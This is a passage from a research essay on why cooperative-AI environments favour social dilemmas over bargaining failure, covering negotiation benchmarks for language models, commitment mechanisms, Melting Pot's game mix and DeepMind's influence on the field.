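The models have a nearly perfect deal rate but lose a third of the value after discounting. Liang and Xu describe the discounted figure as a stress test, because language models exchange offers in seconds and the real loss from each round may be small. Discounting also changes the rankings. Gemini-2.5-Flash and Qwen3-Max both captured 98.7% of the surplus before discounting. After discounting, Gemini had 79.3%, the highest share of the nine models, and the slower Qwen had 50.8%, the lowest. Even when the two sides agree on the ideal contract, an evaluator still has to decide how to weigh speed against value.

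Even before discounting, failed negotiations accounted for only about a quarter of the lost surplus. Most of the rest came from deals with the wrong quantity, and some from deals that lost money for one side. The weakest group of models accepted these loss-making deals 19.2% of the time, and each such deal counts as a success in the deal rate.

Liang and Xu also paired leading models from different companies. All 1,440 of these negotiations ended in agreement, and each pairing captured more than 95% of the surplus before discounting. This cross-play experiment had private information, conflicting interests and a proper baseline, so a shortage of measures does not explain why it did not reveal bargaining failure.

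The two baselines also show why raw efficiency scores can mislead. A score of 95% is below what rational negotiators achieve in the supply-chain game, where trade is always worthwhile, but well above what they would achieve in Myerson and Satterthwaite's uniform case. Reporting the baseline alongside the agents' efficiency would let researchers compare environments without reducing every kind of success to one number.

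The lack of a common measure explains little of the imbalance. Social dilemma researchers managed without one, and economists had a baseline for bargaining under private information decades before Clean Up existed. But scoring a bargaining game with private information does take more work than scoring a commons game, where the designer can add up the rewards and publish the total. The designer of the bargaining game has to work out what rational agents would achieve, and the answer changes with the rules and the distribution of valuations. Liang and Xu could build on a solution to their game published in 2015, but it covered only negotiations that the seller opens, so they had to derive the equilibrium for the other half themselves.

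## What hidden information and commitment cost to build

Bargaining environments may also be scarce because they take more work to build. A game about hidden information or commitment needs more parts than a commons game, and each part affects the others. If this extra work is the main reason for the shortage, simple bargaining games should be common and elaborate ones rare.

### What a designer adds to a commons game

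In GovSim's fishery, the designer can immediately see that the group can sustain a catch of at most 50 tons a month. To turn the fishery into a test of bargaining failure, the designer may need to add up to six things.

Each agent needs private information, such as its cost of fishing. If every cost is either high or low, five agents have 32 possible combinations of costs. With ten possible costs each, they have 100,000. An agent in training has to encounter enough of these combinations to learn how to act given its own cost. The reference solution grows too, because it has to specify what an agent with each possible cost would do.

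Agents also form beliefs about what the others are hiding, which makes the game much harder to solve. Suppose that, in the fighting-cost example from the background section, A can make a second offer before anyone fights. A high-cost B may now refuse the first offer of 10 in order to look like a low-cost B. If it does so one time in three, a refusal raises the chance that B's cost is low from 50% to 75%, and A's best second offer is 40, so the bluff gets B a better offer. But if every high-cost B bluffed, A would learn nothing from a refusal and would offer 10 again. With even one extra round, the designer has to find strategies and beliefs that are consistent with each other. In training, each agent has to draw conclusions from the behaviour of a partner that is still learning.

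Commitments need rules about what agents can promise, who sees the promise and what stops an agent from breaking it. Agents then have to learn what to promise as well as how to act. Each promise that an agent can make or withhold doubles the number of situations the reference solution has to cover.

An outside option gives an agent a reason to refuse a bad deal, and a cost of delay or conflict gives it a reason to settle. Each can be a single number, but the results may depend heavily on the value chosen. In the one-offer version of the fighting-cost example, A stops gambling once its own cost of fighting is above 20, so the designer must re-solve the game for each setting. Training also becomes harder, because an agent that rightly walks away can earn the same reward as one that misses a good deal.

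Finally, cross-play needs partners from separate training runs. Ten agents take ten training runs instead of one, and if each can play either side, they make 100 pairings, 90 of which are cross-play. An equilibrium is a limited reference point because it assumes that the partner plays the same equilibrium. The designer has to calculate a best response to each actual partner to know the best possible result against it.

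Because these demands multiply, a designer who tried two settings for each of the other five parts, with ten partners, would have to run 32 × 100 = 3,200 combinations.

### Two AIs that both demand 60%

Commitment is especially delicate to build because small changes to the rules can create or remove the failure the designer wants to study. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between powerful AI systems, gives an example in a research agenda. Two AIs dispute a resource, and each can hand over to a successor that will always demand 60% of it. Because each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before seeing that the other has done the same.

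To build this example, a designer must choose how long verification takes. Suppose each AI becomes ready to lock in its demand at a random moment within ten minutes, and locks it in unless it has already verified that the other AI has locked in its own. If verification is immediate, they never clash. If it takes one minute, they clash 19% of the time, and if it takes five minutes, 75% of the time. The AIs follow the same strategy in all three cases, so the differences in failure rate come entirely from the designer's choice.

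AIs that understand the delay might hold back from locking in their demands. Suppose the resource is worth 100 and they decide at the same moment. If both lock in their demands, they fight and get 10 each. If only one does, it gets 60 and the other accepts the remaining 40. If neither does, they get 50 each.

| | B locks in 60 | B stays flexible |
|---|---|---|
| A locks in 60 | 10, 10 | 60, 40 |
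| A stays flexible | 40, 60 | 50, 50 |

Each AI wants to lock in its demand only if the other does not. If nothing distinguishes them, each locks with probability 1/4 in equilibrium, so both lock and end up fighting one time in 16. If each got 30 from a fight instead of 10, each would lock with probability 1/2, and they would fight one time in four. Each fight would waste half as much, but the average waste would rise from 5 to 10.

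Making commitments revocable may not solve the problem. Suppose each AI demands 60% unless it verifies that the other has made an incompatible commitment. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that an AI known to back down invites high demands, so both may prefer commitments they cannot revoke. With the payoffs in the table, if two revocable commitments cancel out and leave an equal split, a revocable commitment earns exactly what flexibility earns, and the AIs face the same choice as before.

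Theory does not yet settle which timing rule to use. Existing results on when agents would each agree to a safe Pareto improvement assume that the agents commit independently. The agenda leaves the case where one agent can commit first and influence the other to further research.

### Markov Commitment Games

Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, added commitments to games that agents play in steps. They call the result a Markov Commitment Game. Each step has three stages:

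1. Every agent proposes an action for itself.
2. Every agent sees the proposals and accepts or rejects the combined plan.
3. If all accept, the environment carries out the plan. If any agent rejects it, they all choose their actions independently.

In earlier designs, a promise such as "I will cooperate if you promise the same" refers to the other agent's promise, which may refer back to the first, so the set of possible promises can be infinite. Some designs also require agents to reveal their strategies or source code. A Markov Commitment Game avoids the circular promises and only requires agents to see each other's proposed actions.

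In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the mechanism makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium. An agent that accepts the cooperative plan gets −1, while one that rejects it gets at most −2 because the other agent will then defect. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, so agents may never find the better one. The researchers therefore tested a version of their learning method that penalises proposals likely to leave any agent worse off than if it had acted independently.

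Agents that learn to use commitments need more components than agents that only learn to act. Each needs one policy for proposing, one for accepting and one for acting without an agreement. The learning algorithm also estimates how a change in an agent's proposal would affect the others' willingness to accept. If agents cannot see each other's policies, each must also learn a model of the others.

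The researchers tested the method in four games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents learned to propose and accept mutual cooperation. In the second game, played on a row of four squares, each step forward adds 1 to a player's payoff and subtracts 2 from the other player's. The agents learned to stay back.

In the third game, a player who gives way loses 1 and the other gains 2, while both get nothing if they make the same choice. No single-step plan benefits both, but taking turns gives each an average of 0.5 per step. The agents learned to take turns only after the researchers let them commit to several steps at once, so the designer also has to choose how long commitments last.

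The fourth was a public goods game. Training time rose from 4 hours with two agents to 32 hours with ten. More than 99% of the joint proposals won everyone's agreement at every group size, but the payoffs point to a disagreement over who contributes. With five agents, the total payoff would be 2.5 if everyone contributed and 2.0 if one agent did not, and the reported average was 1.99. When one agent does not contribute, each contributor gains 0.2 and the free-rider gains 1.2. Everyone therefore has a reason to accept the plan but would prefer to be the free-rider, which creates a bargaining problem inside a social dilemma. With ten agents, the average total corresponds to about 7.3 contributors, just above the minimum of seven at which contributing is better than having no agreement.

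The mechanism would not settle asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky. If player 1 proposes Bach and player 2 proposes Stravinsky, the combined plan sends them to different concerts, where both get nothing, so they reject it and return to the original game. The penalty on harmful proposals also does not help, because both players prefer either concert to choosing at random on their own.

The mechanism could not reproduce the clash over 60% either, because no agent can bind itself without everyone's consent. Zhu and colleagues designed their commitments to make cooperation possible, but the consent requirement rules out the unilateral commitments that make bargaining fail. The games also contain no private information.

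### Binding commitments among many parties

The benchmark that Benac and colleagues built at Harvard comes closer, because two players can bind themselves without waiting for the rest. They based it partly on interviews with professional negotiators, who often build agreements through a series of smaller deals. Each player has a list of possible promises and can't withdraw a promise after making it. The promises contribute to goals that some players want and others oppose. Some goals count in proportion to the promises made towards them, while others count only when every required promise has been made. Players take turns choosing a partner and proposing a deal, in which each side can make up to two new promises. They receive payoffs only at the end.

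Early promises are hard to value, as one of the benchmark's traps shows. Two players can complete a goal worth 30 to each. The proposer bundles this with a second promise that raises the proposer's payoff by 10 and lowers the partner's by 25. The partner still gains 5 from the bundle, so a player who looks only at the immediate payoff accepts. But the partner could refuse and get the 30 later without the harmful promise, since both players want to complete the shared goal.

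The standard game has ten players and 15 goals. If each player has one possible promise, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of promises. With two promises each there are about a million, and with five there are about 10¹⁵. A player with five promises can also open with any of 2,304 combinations of partner and deal, counting an empty deal with each partner. The researchers therefore calculated exact solutions only for games with one or two promises per player. In larger games, they measured the players' total gain over a baseline in which everyone acted alone.

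They tested three simple rules for predicting how a partly completed negotiation would end, and none worked well everywhere. One rule assumes that other players will complete harmful goals whenever it suits them. In games with opposed interests, this rule beat the baseline by 54 points when most payoffs were positive, but fell 197 points below it when most were negative and the game contained traps. The tests took about two days in total on one computer with 32 GB of memory, so computing power for the simple rules was not the obstacle.

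Two agents trained by reinforcement learning ended up about 45 points below the baseline on average, a shortfall of less than two standard errors. The agent with the better-documented training had practised on only 250 negotiations, 25 for each of ten games. By comparison, Zhu and colleagues used 10,000 training rounds with batches of 128 for the Prisoner's Dilemma alone. The results are therefore not strong evidence that commitments are hard to learn, and they do not show how well the agents would have done with more practice.

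In the tested version, all players know each other's preferences and use the same rule to predict the future, so a proposer can work out exactly which offers its partner will accept. This leaves out much of what makes bargaining fail, such as misjudging a partner's limit or having different ideas of fairness. The software can hide preferences or let several pairs negotiate at once, but the researchers left these options for later work. They also warn that scores are comparable only within one set of rules, so every new variant would need its own results.

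Language models now let designers produce large scenarios without writing them by hand. One group of researchers used GPT-5.2 to turn position papers from a role-playing exercise on climate negotiations into games with 22 players and 45 goals. When they ran the process five times on the same papers, the players' possible actions were nearly the same each time, with an average similarity of 0.96 on a scale where 1 is identical. The goals varied more, with a similarity of 0.79. Designers still have to check that a generated scenario represents the original dispute.

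### Training language models to trade

In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, a buyer and a seller negotiate the price of one item, and each has a limit that the other cannot see. Adding these limits took little work. The researchers collected 2,332 products from Craigslist and Amazon, with a high and a low reference price for each, and a program draws the limits at random around those prices. For a laptop with reference prices of $800 and $1,500, the seller's limit falls between $480 and $720 and the buyer's between $320 and $1,570. In about 35% of cases, no deal can benefit both sides, and the agents should walk away.

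The agents act through commands, so a program does not have to guess whether an agent that mentions $900 is making an offer. They can make an offer, answer one, send a message, look up past prices, quit or wait for a reply. A deal is made only when an agent accepts a formal offer. Each agent can use three commands per turn, and a negotiation lasts at most ten rounds.

Five models, including GPT-4.1 and o3, played 15,000 negotiations. All five are now well behind the leading systems. When a deal was possible, they reached one 95.4% of the time against copies of themselves and 93.5% of the time against other models. The lowest rate was 83.0%, when Gemini-2.5-Flash bought from Gemini-2.5-Pro. The environment produces some breakdowns, but the study's measures do not include an equilibrium baseline, so readers cannot tell from them how many of these breakdowns would have occurred even between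 rational negotiators.

Running such a tournament is fairly cheap. GPT-4.1 cost $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens. In the study's training runs, the instructions took about 2,500 tokens and each round added about 1,100. These figures give a rough estimate of 8 cents for a six-turn negotiation in which GPT-4.1 plays both sides, or $1,200 for 15,000 negotiations. Models that reason at length would cost more.

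Training was harder. The researchers trained two versions of Qwen3, an open-weight model, first to imitate negotiations that DeepSeek-R1 had played against itself and then, with reinforcement learning, to negotiate against GPT-4.1. The table shows how the larger version did as a seller against GPT-4.1 when a deal was possible. The last column multiplies the other two to estimate how much of the available surplus the seller captured overall.

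| Stage | Deal rate | Share of surplus in completed deals | Overall share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 97.3% | 39.4% | 38% |
| After imitation | 49.3% | 58.0% | 29% |
| After reinforcement learning | 99.0% | 40.2% | 40% |

Imitation taught the seller to hold out for better prices, but the seller lost half the deals. Reinforcement learning recovered the deals but removed most of the gain in price. The researchers attribute this to the reward, which gave extra points for closing a profitable deal and none for walking away or closing at a loss. The reward therefore did not distinguish a sensible refusal from a bad agreement. When no deal could benefit both sides, the smaller model, selling to o3-mini, accepted a loss 4% of the time before training, 0.25% after imitation and 6.5% after reinforcement learning.

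The training also needed a server with eight H100 processors, six to generate negotiations and two to update the model. When a negotiation exceeded the length limit, the program had to end it with an artificial reply. An early version marked these replies with a double quotation mark, so the training discouraged the model from using quotation marks late in a conversation. A commons game with long conversations would have the same problem, so the problem comes from training language models and not from bargaining.

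### How well cost explains the gap

Simple bargaining games take little work to build, so difficulty does not explain why they are rare. Asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky consists of four pairs of numbers. The asymmetric Coin Game that Stastny and colleagues built in 2021 changes the rules of an existing grid world. The clash over 60% also fits in a two-by-two table once the designer has chosen the timing. Zhu and colleagues had already done the harder work of building a commitment mechanism, which they tested on games with identical players. They could have added asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky by replacing one payoff table.

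Ordinary grid worlds don't take much work to build either. For *Environment Design for Cooperative AI*, a master's dissertation at the University of Edinburgh, Amo (2023) designed three new environments and tested existing algorithms on them. The environments are fully cooperative games in which all agents share one reward, so they avoid most of the difficulties described above. Yet researchers in that area also rely on very few environments. Amo cites a survey which found that more than 60% of the papers on cooperative reinforcement learning from 2021 used only one of two environments. Something other than the difficulty of building in hidden information must have kept the range so narrow there.

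But a prototype takes less work to build than a dependable benchmark. The most popular environment in that survey, a set of combat scenarios based on the game StarCraft II, needed a second version because the original was not random enough. A bargaining environment has more rules that can go wrong in this way, and each correction can change the reference solution.

The growth in negotiation benchmarks since 2024 better fits the explanation that bargaining environments were scarce because they were hard to build. Language models can negotiate without special training, and models from different companies provide ready-made partners for cross-play. But easier access to partners also helped social dilemma research, as GovSim and CoopEval show. The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition had already combined hidden preferences with separately built partners since 2010, mostly by using hand-written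 agents.

Programming effort also does not explain why early commitments are still missing. The bilateral trade environment already separates binding offers from conversation. A designer could add a command that stops the buyer from paying more than a stated price and notifies the seller, much like the bet that Schelling's house buyer makes. It would be harder to decide when the seller sees the notice and whether the seller can commit in the meantime, and to work out how rational agents would behave under those rules.

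Researchers can publish without answering the last question. The bilateral trade study reports deal rates and shares of the surplus, and Benac and colleagues compare large games with a baseline of no negotiation. Both groups built environments without a reference solution, although this limits what their results mean. Expense and difficulty are most convincing as an explanation for the lack of environments that combine hidden information, early commitments and many separately trained agents, because the designer has to pay for the training runs and also solve a game whose solution depends on every rule about timing.

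## How far DeepMind's environments set the pattern

The games that researchers study may also depend on who built the first convenient ones. In 2017, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published two papers that turned social dilemmas into small video games for learning agents. The laboratory later released Melting Pot, a suite of such games with free code and standard tests, and Concordia, the simulator used for the 2024 contest. Anyone with a new method for cooperation could download these games and compare results with earlier papers, while researchers studying bargaining failure had fewer ready-made games and earlier results to draw on.

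This advantage can grow over time, because researchers tend to improve the tools that people already use. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a faster suite of social dilemmas because older environments such as Melting Pot need a lot of computing power. Its authors include Joel Leibo of DeepMind, who led one of the 2017 papers and the first version of Melting Pot, and Yali Du, who had reviewed the field with him in 2023. New papers also still cite the originals. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026), for example, cites both of DeepMind's 2017 papers.

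### The definition of a sequential social dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating is a single move. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) wanted games in which agents also have to learn how to cooperate. These games, which they called sequential social dilemmas, last many steps, and cooperating and defecting are policies.

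The definition uses four payoffs from a two-player game. Each player gets *R* if both cooperate and *P* if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets *T* and the cooperator gets *S*. The game is a social dilemma if it meets four conditions:

- *R* > *P*, so mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection.
- *R* > *S*, so mutual cooperation is better than cooperating alone.
- 2*R* > *T* + *S*, so mutual cooperation is better than taking turns to exploit each other.
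- *T* > *R* or *P* > *S*, so a player may defect out of greed or out of fear.

The Prisoner's Dilemma involves both greed and fear. Chicken involves only greed, and Stag Hunt, where hunting the stag succeeds only if both players join in, involves only fear.

The researchers applied the definition to two games. In Gathering, two players collect apples and can fire a beam that removes the other player for a while. Firing earns no reward itself, so its only use is to get more of the apples. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase prey and earn more if both are close when one catches it.

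To find the four payoffs in Gathering, the researchers trained two groups of agents. One group trained where apples were plentiful and removed players soon returned. These agents rarely fired and served as cooperators. The other group trained where apples were scarce and removal lasted longer, and its agents fired often and served as defectors. The researchers then paired agents from the two groups and entered their average rewards in a two-by-two table. Most of the dilemmas they found in Gathering were Prisoner's Dilemmas, while Wolfpack produced all three kinds.

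The two games could have the same kind of payoff table and still lead to different behaviour. Agents with larger neural networks defected more in Gathering, where aiming the beam takes skill, and less in Wolfpack, where hunting together takes skill. This difference was the researchers' main argument for studying grid worlds as well as payoff tables.

Bach or Stravinsky does not fit the definition, even in the game's symmetric version, where the two agreements give payoffs of 3,2 and 2,3. Choosing Bach cannot count as cooperation, because *R* has to be the same for both players. Defining cooperation as going to the other player's favourite concert, and defection as going to one's own, does not work either. If both players cooperate, they go to different concerts and get nothing, just as they do if both defect, so *R* equals *P* and the first condition fails.

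A game can meet the definition and still allow several ways to cooperate. Leibo and colleagues noted in 2017 that some wolves first found each other and then hunted together, while others found the prey and waited for their partner. Their table, however, has only one cell for mutual cooperation. If two cooperative agents used incompatible methods, the average in that cell would fall, and a reader couldn't tell why from the table.

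The definition does cover one bargaining problem, Chicken. In the 2017 version, mutual cooperation gives each player 3, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets 1. Both (4,1) and (1,4) are equilibria, and each player prefers a different one. Under the definition, holding out for 4 counts as defection, which is reasonable because the players could have had 3 each. The definition therefore covers disputes over who gets more, as long as the game also has an equal outcome that everyone can recognise as cooperation.

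### The commons model

The second paper, *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017), introduced the game that became Commons Harvest. The game was based on laboratory experiments in which people steered figures around a screen to collect a shared resource. Its players could also fire a beam that removed another player for 25 steps.

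Training went through three phases. At first the agents moved at random and the apples stayed plentiful. After about 900 episodes they harvested so efficiently that they stripped the map of apples, and at the low point they collected less than half as many as when moving at random. From about episode 1,500 they learned to remove each other with the beam. Fewer agents were then harvesting at any one time, so the apples recovered, and the total harvest eventually rose slightly above its original level.

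The model therefore included a conflict over distribution from the start. In one experiment, only one of the twelve agents had the beam. It took over a small territory, kept the others out and harvested sustainably, earning more than they did. Inequality also rose on maps where agents could easily exclude each other. People in one of the earlier laboratory experiments had also often divided the resource into territories, which required them to settle who got which part.

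Perolat and colleagues measured efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace, defining peace as the average number of agents still in the game at each step. Du and colleagues' 2023 review lists only the first three as general measures and omits peace, the one that records open conflict. But peace would be a poor measure of bargaining failure in this game, because the total harvest rose as peace declined.

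### Melting Pot

By 2021, researchers had many such games but no accepted way to compare algorithms across them. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, tested how well agents deal with unfamiliar partners. Developers can train agents in a game for as long as they like. The testers then place those agents among a "background population", which the testers have trained separately and kept hidden. The first release had more than 80 of these test scenarios.

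Melting Pot gave the field a standard form of cross-play, which research on bargaining failure also needs. But two choices made it less suitable for bargaining. The suite left out language and turn-based games, which ruled out most ways of exchanging offers. Its first version also fully supported only symmetric games, in which all players have the same observations and actions.

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) added support for players with different roles and expanded the suite to more than 250 scenarios. It gives the number of environments as "over 50" but describes 49 in detail. The table sorts these 49 by the main problem the players face. A number in brackets shows how many versions a game has.

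| Main problem | Number | Environments |
|---|---|---|
| Free-riding, overuse or exploitation | 10 | Clean Up, Coins, Commons Harvest (3), Externality Mushrooms, Factory of the Commons, Gift Refinements, Prisoner's Dilemma (2) |
| Relying on a partner for a better but riskier result | 4 | Boat Race, Coop Mining, Stag Hunt (2) |
| Coordination with mostly shared interests | 16 | Chemistry (4), Collaborative Cooking (7), Daycare, Pure Coordination (2), Rationalizable Coordination (2) |
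| Competition between players or teams | 10 | Hidden Agenda, Paintball (2), Predator Prey (4), Running with Scissors (3) |
| Agreements that the players rank differently | 6 | Allelopathic Harvest, Bach or Stravinsky (2), Chicken (2), Fruit Market |
| Division of territory | 3 | Territory (3) |

Almost any game with several players involves some dispute over shares, so an environment counts here as having conflicting efficient outcomes only if its rules allow distinct agreements, players prefer different ones, and failing to settle on one leaves value unused. Six environments clearly meet this test. The three Territory games arguably do as well, since neighbours have to settle their borders without talking, and fighting can permanently destroy the walls that earn them rewards. In one of the three, separate rooms suggest an obvious division. The first two rows contain 14 environments that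 are social dilemmas or close relatives, so the suite favours social dilemmas by only about two to one.

### Conflicting outcomes in Allelopathic Harvest and Fruit Market

Allelopathic Harvest is effectively a bargaining problem, though it isn't called one. Sixteen players share a field of 348 berry plants, divided equally among red, green and blue. Eight players get a reward of 2 for a red berry, the other eight get 2 for a green berry, and each player gets 1 for a berry of any other colour. Berries of a colour ripen faster the more plants of that colour there are, so a field of one colour ripens three times as fast as the original mixture.

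The following estimates assume that the two groups eat equal numbers of berries as soon as they ripen, and that each group takes its favourite colour first. They ignore the time spent planting. The unit is the number of berries each group eats in a given period with the original mixture, multiplied by the berries' value.

| Field | Red group | Green group |
|---|---|---|
| Original mixture | 1.7 | 1.7 |
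| All red | 6 | 3 |
| All green | 3 | 6 |
| Half red, half green | 3 | 3 |

Both groups prefer either single colour to the original mixture, but they disagree about which colour to plant. If both insist on their own colour and end up with half the field each, each group gets 3. A coin toss between all red and all green would give each group an average of 4.5.

Fruit Market comes closest to ordinary haggling. Apple farmers harvest apples more easily but get more reward from eating bananas, and the reverse is true for banana farmers. Players can offer some number of one fruit for some number of the other, and a trade takes place when two nearby players make matching offers. Both sides gain from trade, but they want different prices.

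### Hidden information and commitment in Melting Pot

The whole suite has hidden information in a broad sense, since players see only part of the map and do not know the rules in advance. A narrower definition requires that a player know something lasting about its own role or preferences that others do not, and two environments clearly meet it. In Hidden Agenda, one player is secretly an impostor, but the two teams have no deal to make because their rewards always add up to zero. In Daycare, a parent does not know which fruit a child can eat, but the child has no reason to mislead the parent. Allelopathic Harvest may be a third, because a player's colour can show what it last planted but not which berry it prefers.

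None of the 49 environments has contracts or other binding promises. The closest thing to a commitment is in Chicken, where players walk around collecting "hawk" and "dove" tokens before they meet. Each player starts with one of each, and the mix it holds when they meet sets the probability of each move. A player that collects five hawk tokens will play hawk with probability 6/7. If its partner notices and collects five dove tokens, the first player gets 4.08 on average and the partner gets 1.94. If both collect five hawk tokens, each gets only 0.92 on average.

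The players may both commit before either learns what the other has done, like Schelling's two bargainers who commit by letter. The commitment is weak, though, because a player can dilute it by collecting tokens of the other kind, and its partner can see what it picks up but not what it holds. Even so, the game shows that a standard grid world can include unilateral early commitment.

Melting Pot's bargaining games are also limited as tests of bargaining failure. Its Bach or Stravinsky is the symmetric version, in which normative disagreement hardly arises. In its Chicken, two doves get 3 each, and when a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets 5 and the dove gets 2. Players who take turns being the hawk therefore average 3.5 each, more than they would get as two doves. This means the game fails the third condition in the 2017 definition of a social dilemma, but it also makes alternating an obvious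 fair solution.

The six clear bargaining environments account for 39 of the suite's scenarios. In many of these, the partners follow a fixed plan, such as always choosing Bach, and the tested agent scores well by going along. Agapiou and colleagues score each test by the average reward of the tested agents and acknowledge that this ignores how rewards are distributed. The tests can therefore show that an agent adapts to a stubborn partner, but not what would happen if two developers each trained a stubborn agent.

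### Coin Game, OpenSpiel and negotiation agents

DeepMind created Clean Up, Commons Harvest and Melting Pot, three of the five representative social dilemma tasks in the 2023 review. The other two, Coin Game and Level-Based Foraging, came from outside DeepMind. Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich, then at Facebook's AI laboratory, introduced Coin Game in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (2017).

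Coin Game is not fully independent evidence, because Lerer and Peysakhovich cited both of DeepMind's 2017 papers. However, they also cited Deal or No Deal, a negotiation task from the same year. Researchers in multi-agent learning could have adopted either task, but Coin Game became a standard test.

DeepMind also supplied bargaining games. The *Available games* list for OpenSpiel, its free library for research on games, includes Colored Trails, in which players negotiate over chips they need to cross a coloured board. The copy of the list in the code repository also includes a game called Bargaining. OpenSpiel has its own Coin Game too, unrelated to Lerer and Peysakhovich's, in which players know their own preferences but not each other's and have to work out what their partner wants.

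DeepMind researchers also built agents that negotiate and agents that play Diplomacy. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) cites both lines of work. DeepMind did not overlook bargaining, but it never gave the bargaining games the same prominence as Melting Pot.

### *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*

*Open Problems*, by Dafoe and colleagues, sets out an agenda for research on cooperation, and seven of its eight authors worked at DeepMind. The paper describes the new field as pointing "away from zero-sum games and towards social dilemmas". Out of context, this looks like strong evidence that DeepMind steered researchers away from bargaining.

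The paper's main concern, however, was that AI researchers paid too much attention to games such as chess and Go, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Its evidence was a count of citations to papers sorted by keyword. In machine learning and reinforcement learning, about 10% to 15% of citations to multi-agent work went to papers on pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics and 4% in other multi-agent research. Compared with chess, both the Prisoner's Dilemma and Bach or Stravinsky would have been a step towards cooperation.

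The agenda also covers most of the causes of bargaining failure. It uses Chicken to show why talking may not help, since a driver who hears that the other will go straight can pretend not to believe it. It discusses incentives to misrepresent preferences and cites Fearon and Powell for the view that rational parties fail to cooperate because of information or commitment problems. It also describes bargaining as neglected in AI alignment research.

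The agenda mostly presents commitment as a remedy. In its account of Chicken, one driver commits to going straight and the other swerves, which avoids the crash. It warns that the skills behind cooperation can also serve coercion, but its section on how commitments work gives little attention to what happens when both drivers commit. A designer who followed this part of the agenda would be more likely to build a game in which commitments help than one in which they conflict.

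### Whether DeepMind caused the preference or inherited it

Scholars in other fields had objected to the dominance of the Prisoner's Dilemma long before DeepMind built its first grid world. In international relations, Duncan Snidal argued in 1985 that many problems between states are coordination problems, which need different institutions. States in a Prisoner's Dilemma need a way to stop each other from cheating. Agreements in a coordination problem are largely self-enforcing, but states may disagree about which one to choose.

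Richard McAdams made a similar complaint about legal scholarship in 2008. He argued that lawyers who think only of the Prisoner's Dilemma see law mainly as a source of penalties, and miss that it can also help people coordinate by making one solution stand out. The game theorist Ken Binmore objected in 1998 to the attention that tit-for-tat had received as a solution to the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and wanted more work on how players choose among the many equilibria of repeated play.

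The preference for social dilemmas began before 2017, or these complaints would make little sense. DeepMind's papers show where it came from. Leibo and colleagues open their 2017 paper by saying that games like the Prisoner's Dilemma had guided the study of social dilemmas for decades. They took their four conditions from a 2002 paper on learning in social dilemmas and cite work from 1996 on reinforcement learning in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The commons game draws on a separate body of research, on how communities manage fisheries and pastures.

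Melting Pot deliberately continued this pattern. In 2021, Leibo and colleagues wrote that they wanted it to cover the kinds of situation "commonly studied in multi-agent reinforcement learning", and a suite built that way will reproduce whatever imbalance the field already has.

How researchers used Melting Pot 2.0 is a better test of whether supply shaped their choices. From 2022, they could run Bach or Stravinsky, Chicken and Fruit Market with the same code as Clean Up. If a lack of ready-made games had been limiting work on bargaining, that work should then have increased. The 2023 review came too soon to show such a change, since most of the methods it covers are older. But Guo and colleagues had more than two years to notice any new demand, and their 2025 suite still concentrated on social dilemmas. They checked each environment with a Schelling diagram, which compares what a player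 earns by cooperating or defecting as the number of other cooperators changes. Bach or Stravinsky would fail this check because neither choice is defection.

GovSim and CoopEval are better evidence than *SocialJax*, which is not independent because Leibo co-wrote it. Both test language models and did not need DeepMind's grid worlds, yet they also use commons games and the Prisoner's Dilemma. Researchers already preferred social dilemmas, and DeepMind made them easier to study and gave them a standard form in reinforcement learning. Its influence explains why so many papers use Clean Up and Commons Harvest better than it explains why researchers chose social dilemmas in the first place.

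## Where the explanations disagree and what the evidence shows

The explanations make different predictions about bargaining environments that already exist. If the obstacle is the difficulty of building environments, one that is easy to use should spread once someone releases it, and rare features should become common once building gets easier. If the obstacle is scoring, researchers should be using bargaining games where the usual welfare functions agree and avoiding those where they conflict. If it is the lack of a common measure, researchers should keep building new environments instead of reusing each other's. If researchers mainly follow DeepMind's example or an older habit, commons games should stay dominant even when alternatives become available.

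### Reuse of the 2021 games and the commons games

Repeated asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky takes almost no work to build and almost no compute to run. Stastny and colleagues introduced it in 2021 together with the asymmetric Coin Game. Three searches of arXiv, the main preprint server for computer science, on 6 December 2026 found no later paper that used either game. Such searches can miss papers that mention a game only in their experiments, so this is weak evidence of neglect.

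Researchers kept reimplementing the original Coin Game after the asymmetric version appeared. *JaxMARL* (2023), a library of fast multi-agent environments, did so two years later, with the same rewards for both players. Guo and colleagues did so again in SocialJax in 2025.

Many researchers publish code on GitHub, where users can star a project to bookmark it or fork it to make their own copy. Stars and forks are a rough measure of interest. The counts below come from Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software; SourcePulse's *sequential_social_dilemma_games* page; and the GitHub profiles of Piatti and Welfare Diplomacy's lead author (mukobi).

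| Project | Stars | Forks | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melting Pot | 729 | 139 | Ecosyste.ms, about September 2025 |
| Open-source Clean Up and Harvest | 412 | – | SourcePulse, May 2026 |
| GovSim | 78 | 22 | Profile of Piatti, 22 July 2026 |
| Welfare Diplomacy | 35 | 7 | Profile of mukobi, 16 April 2026 |

Older projects have had longer to collect stars, and Melting Pot's figures cover the whole suite, including its bargaining games. The project in the second row is more specific. Eugene Vinitsky and others created it around 2019, before Melting Pot existed, as an open version of DeepMind's two commons games. So researchers outside DeepMind were willing to build games themselves when they wanted to use them.

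Computing requirements do not explain the difference either. Melting Pot spread even though Guo and colleagues put the hardware needed for training in it at more than 1,000 processors. Repeated Bach or Stravinsky apparently did not spread, although it can run on a laptop.

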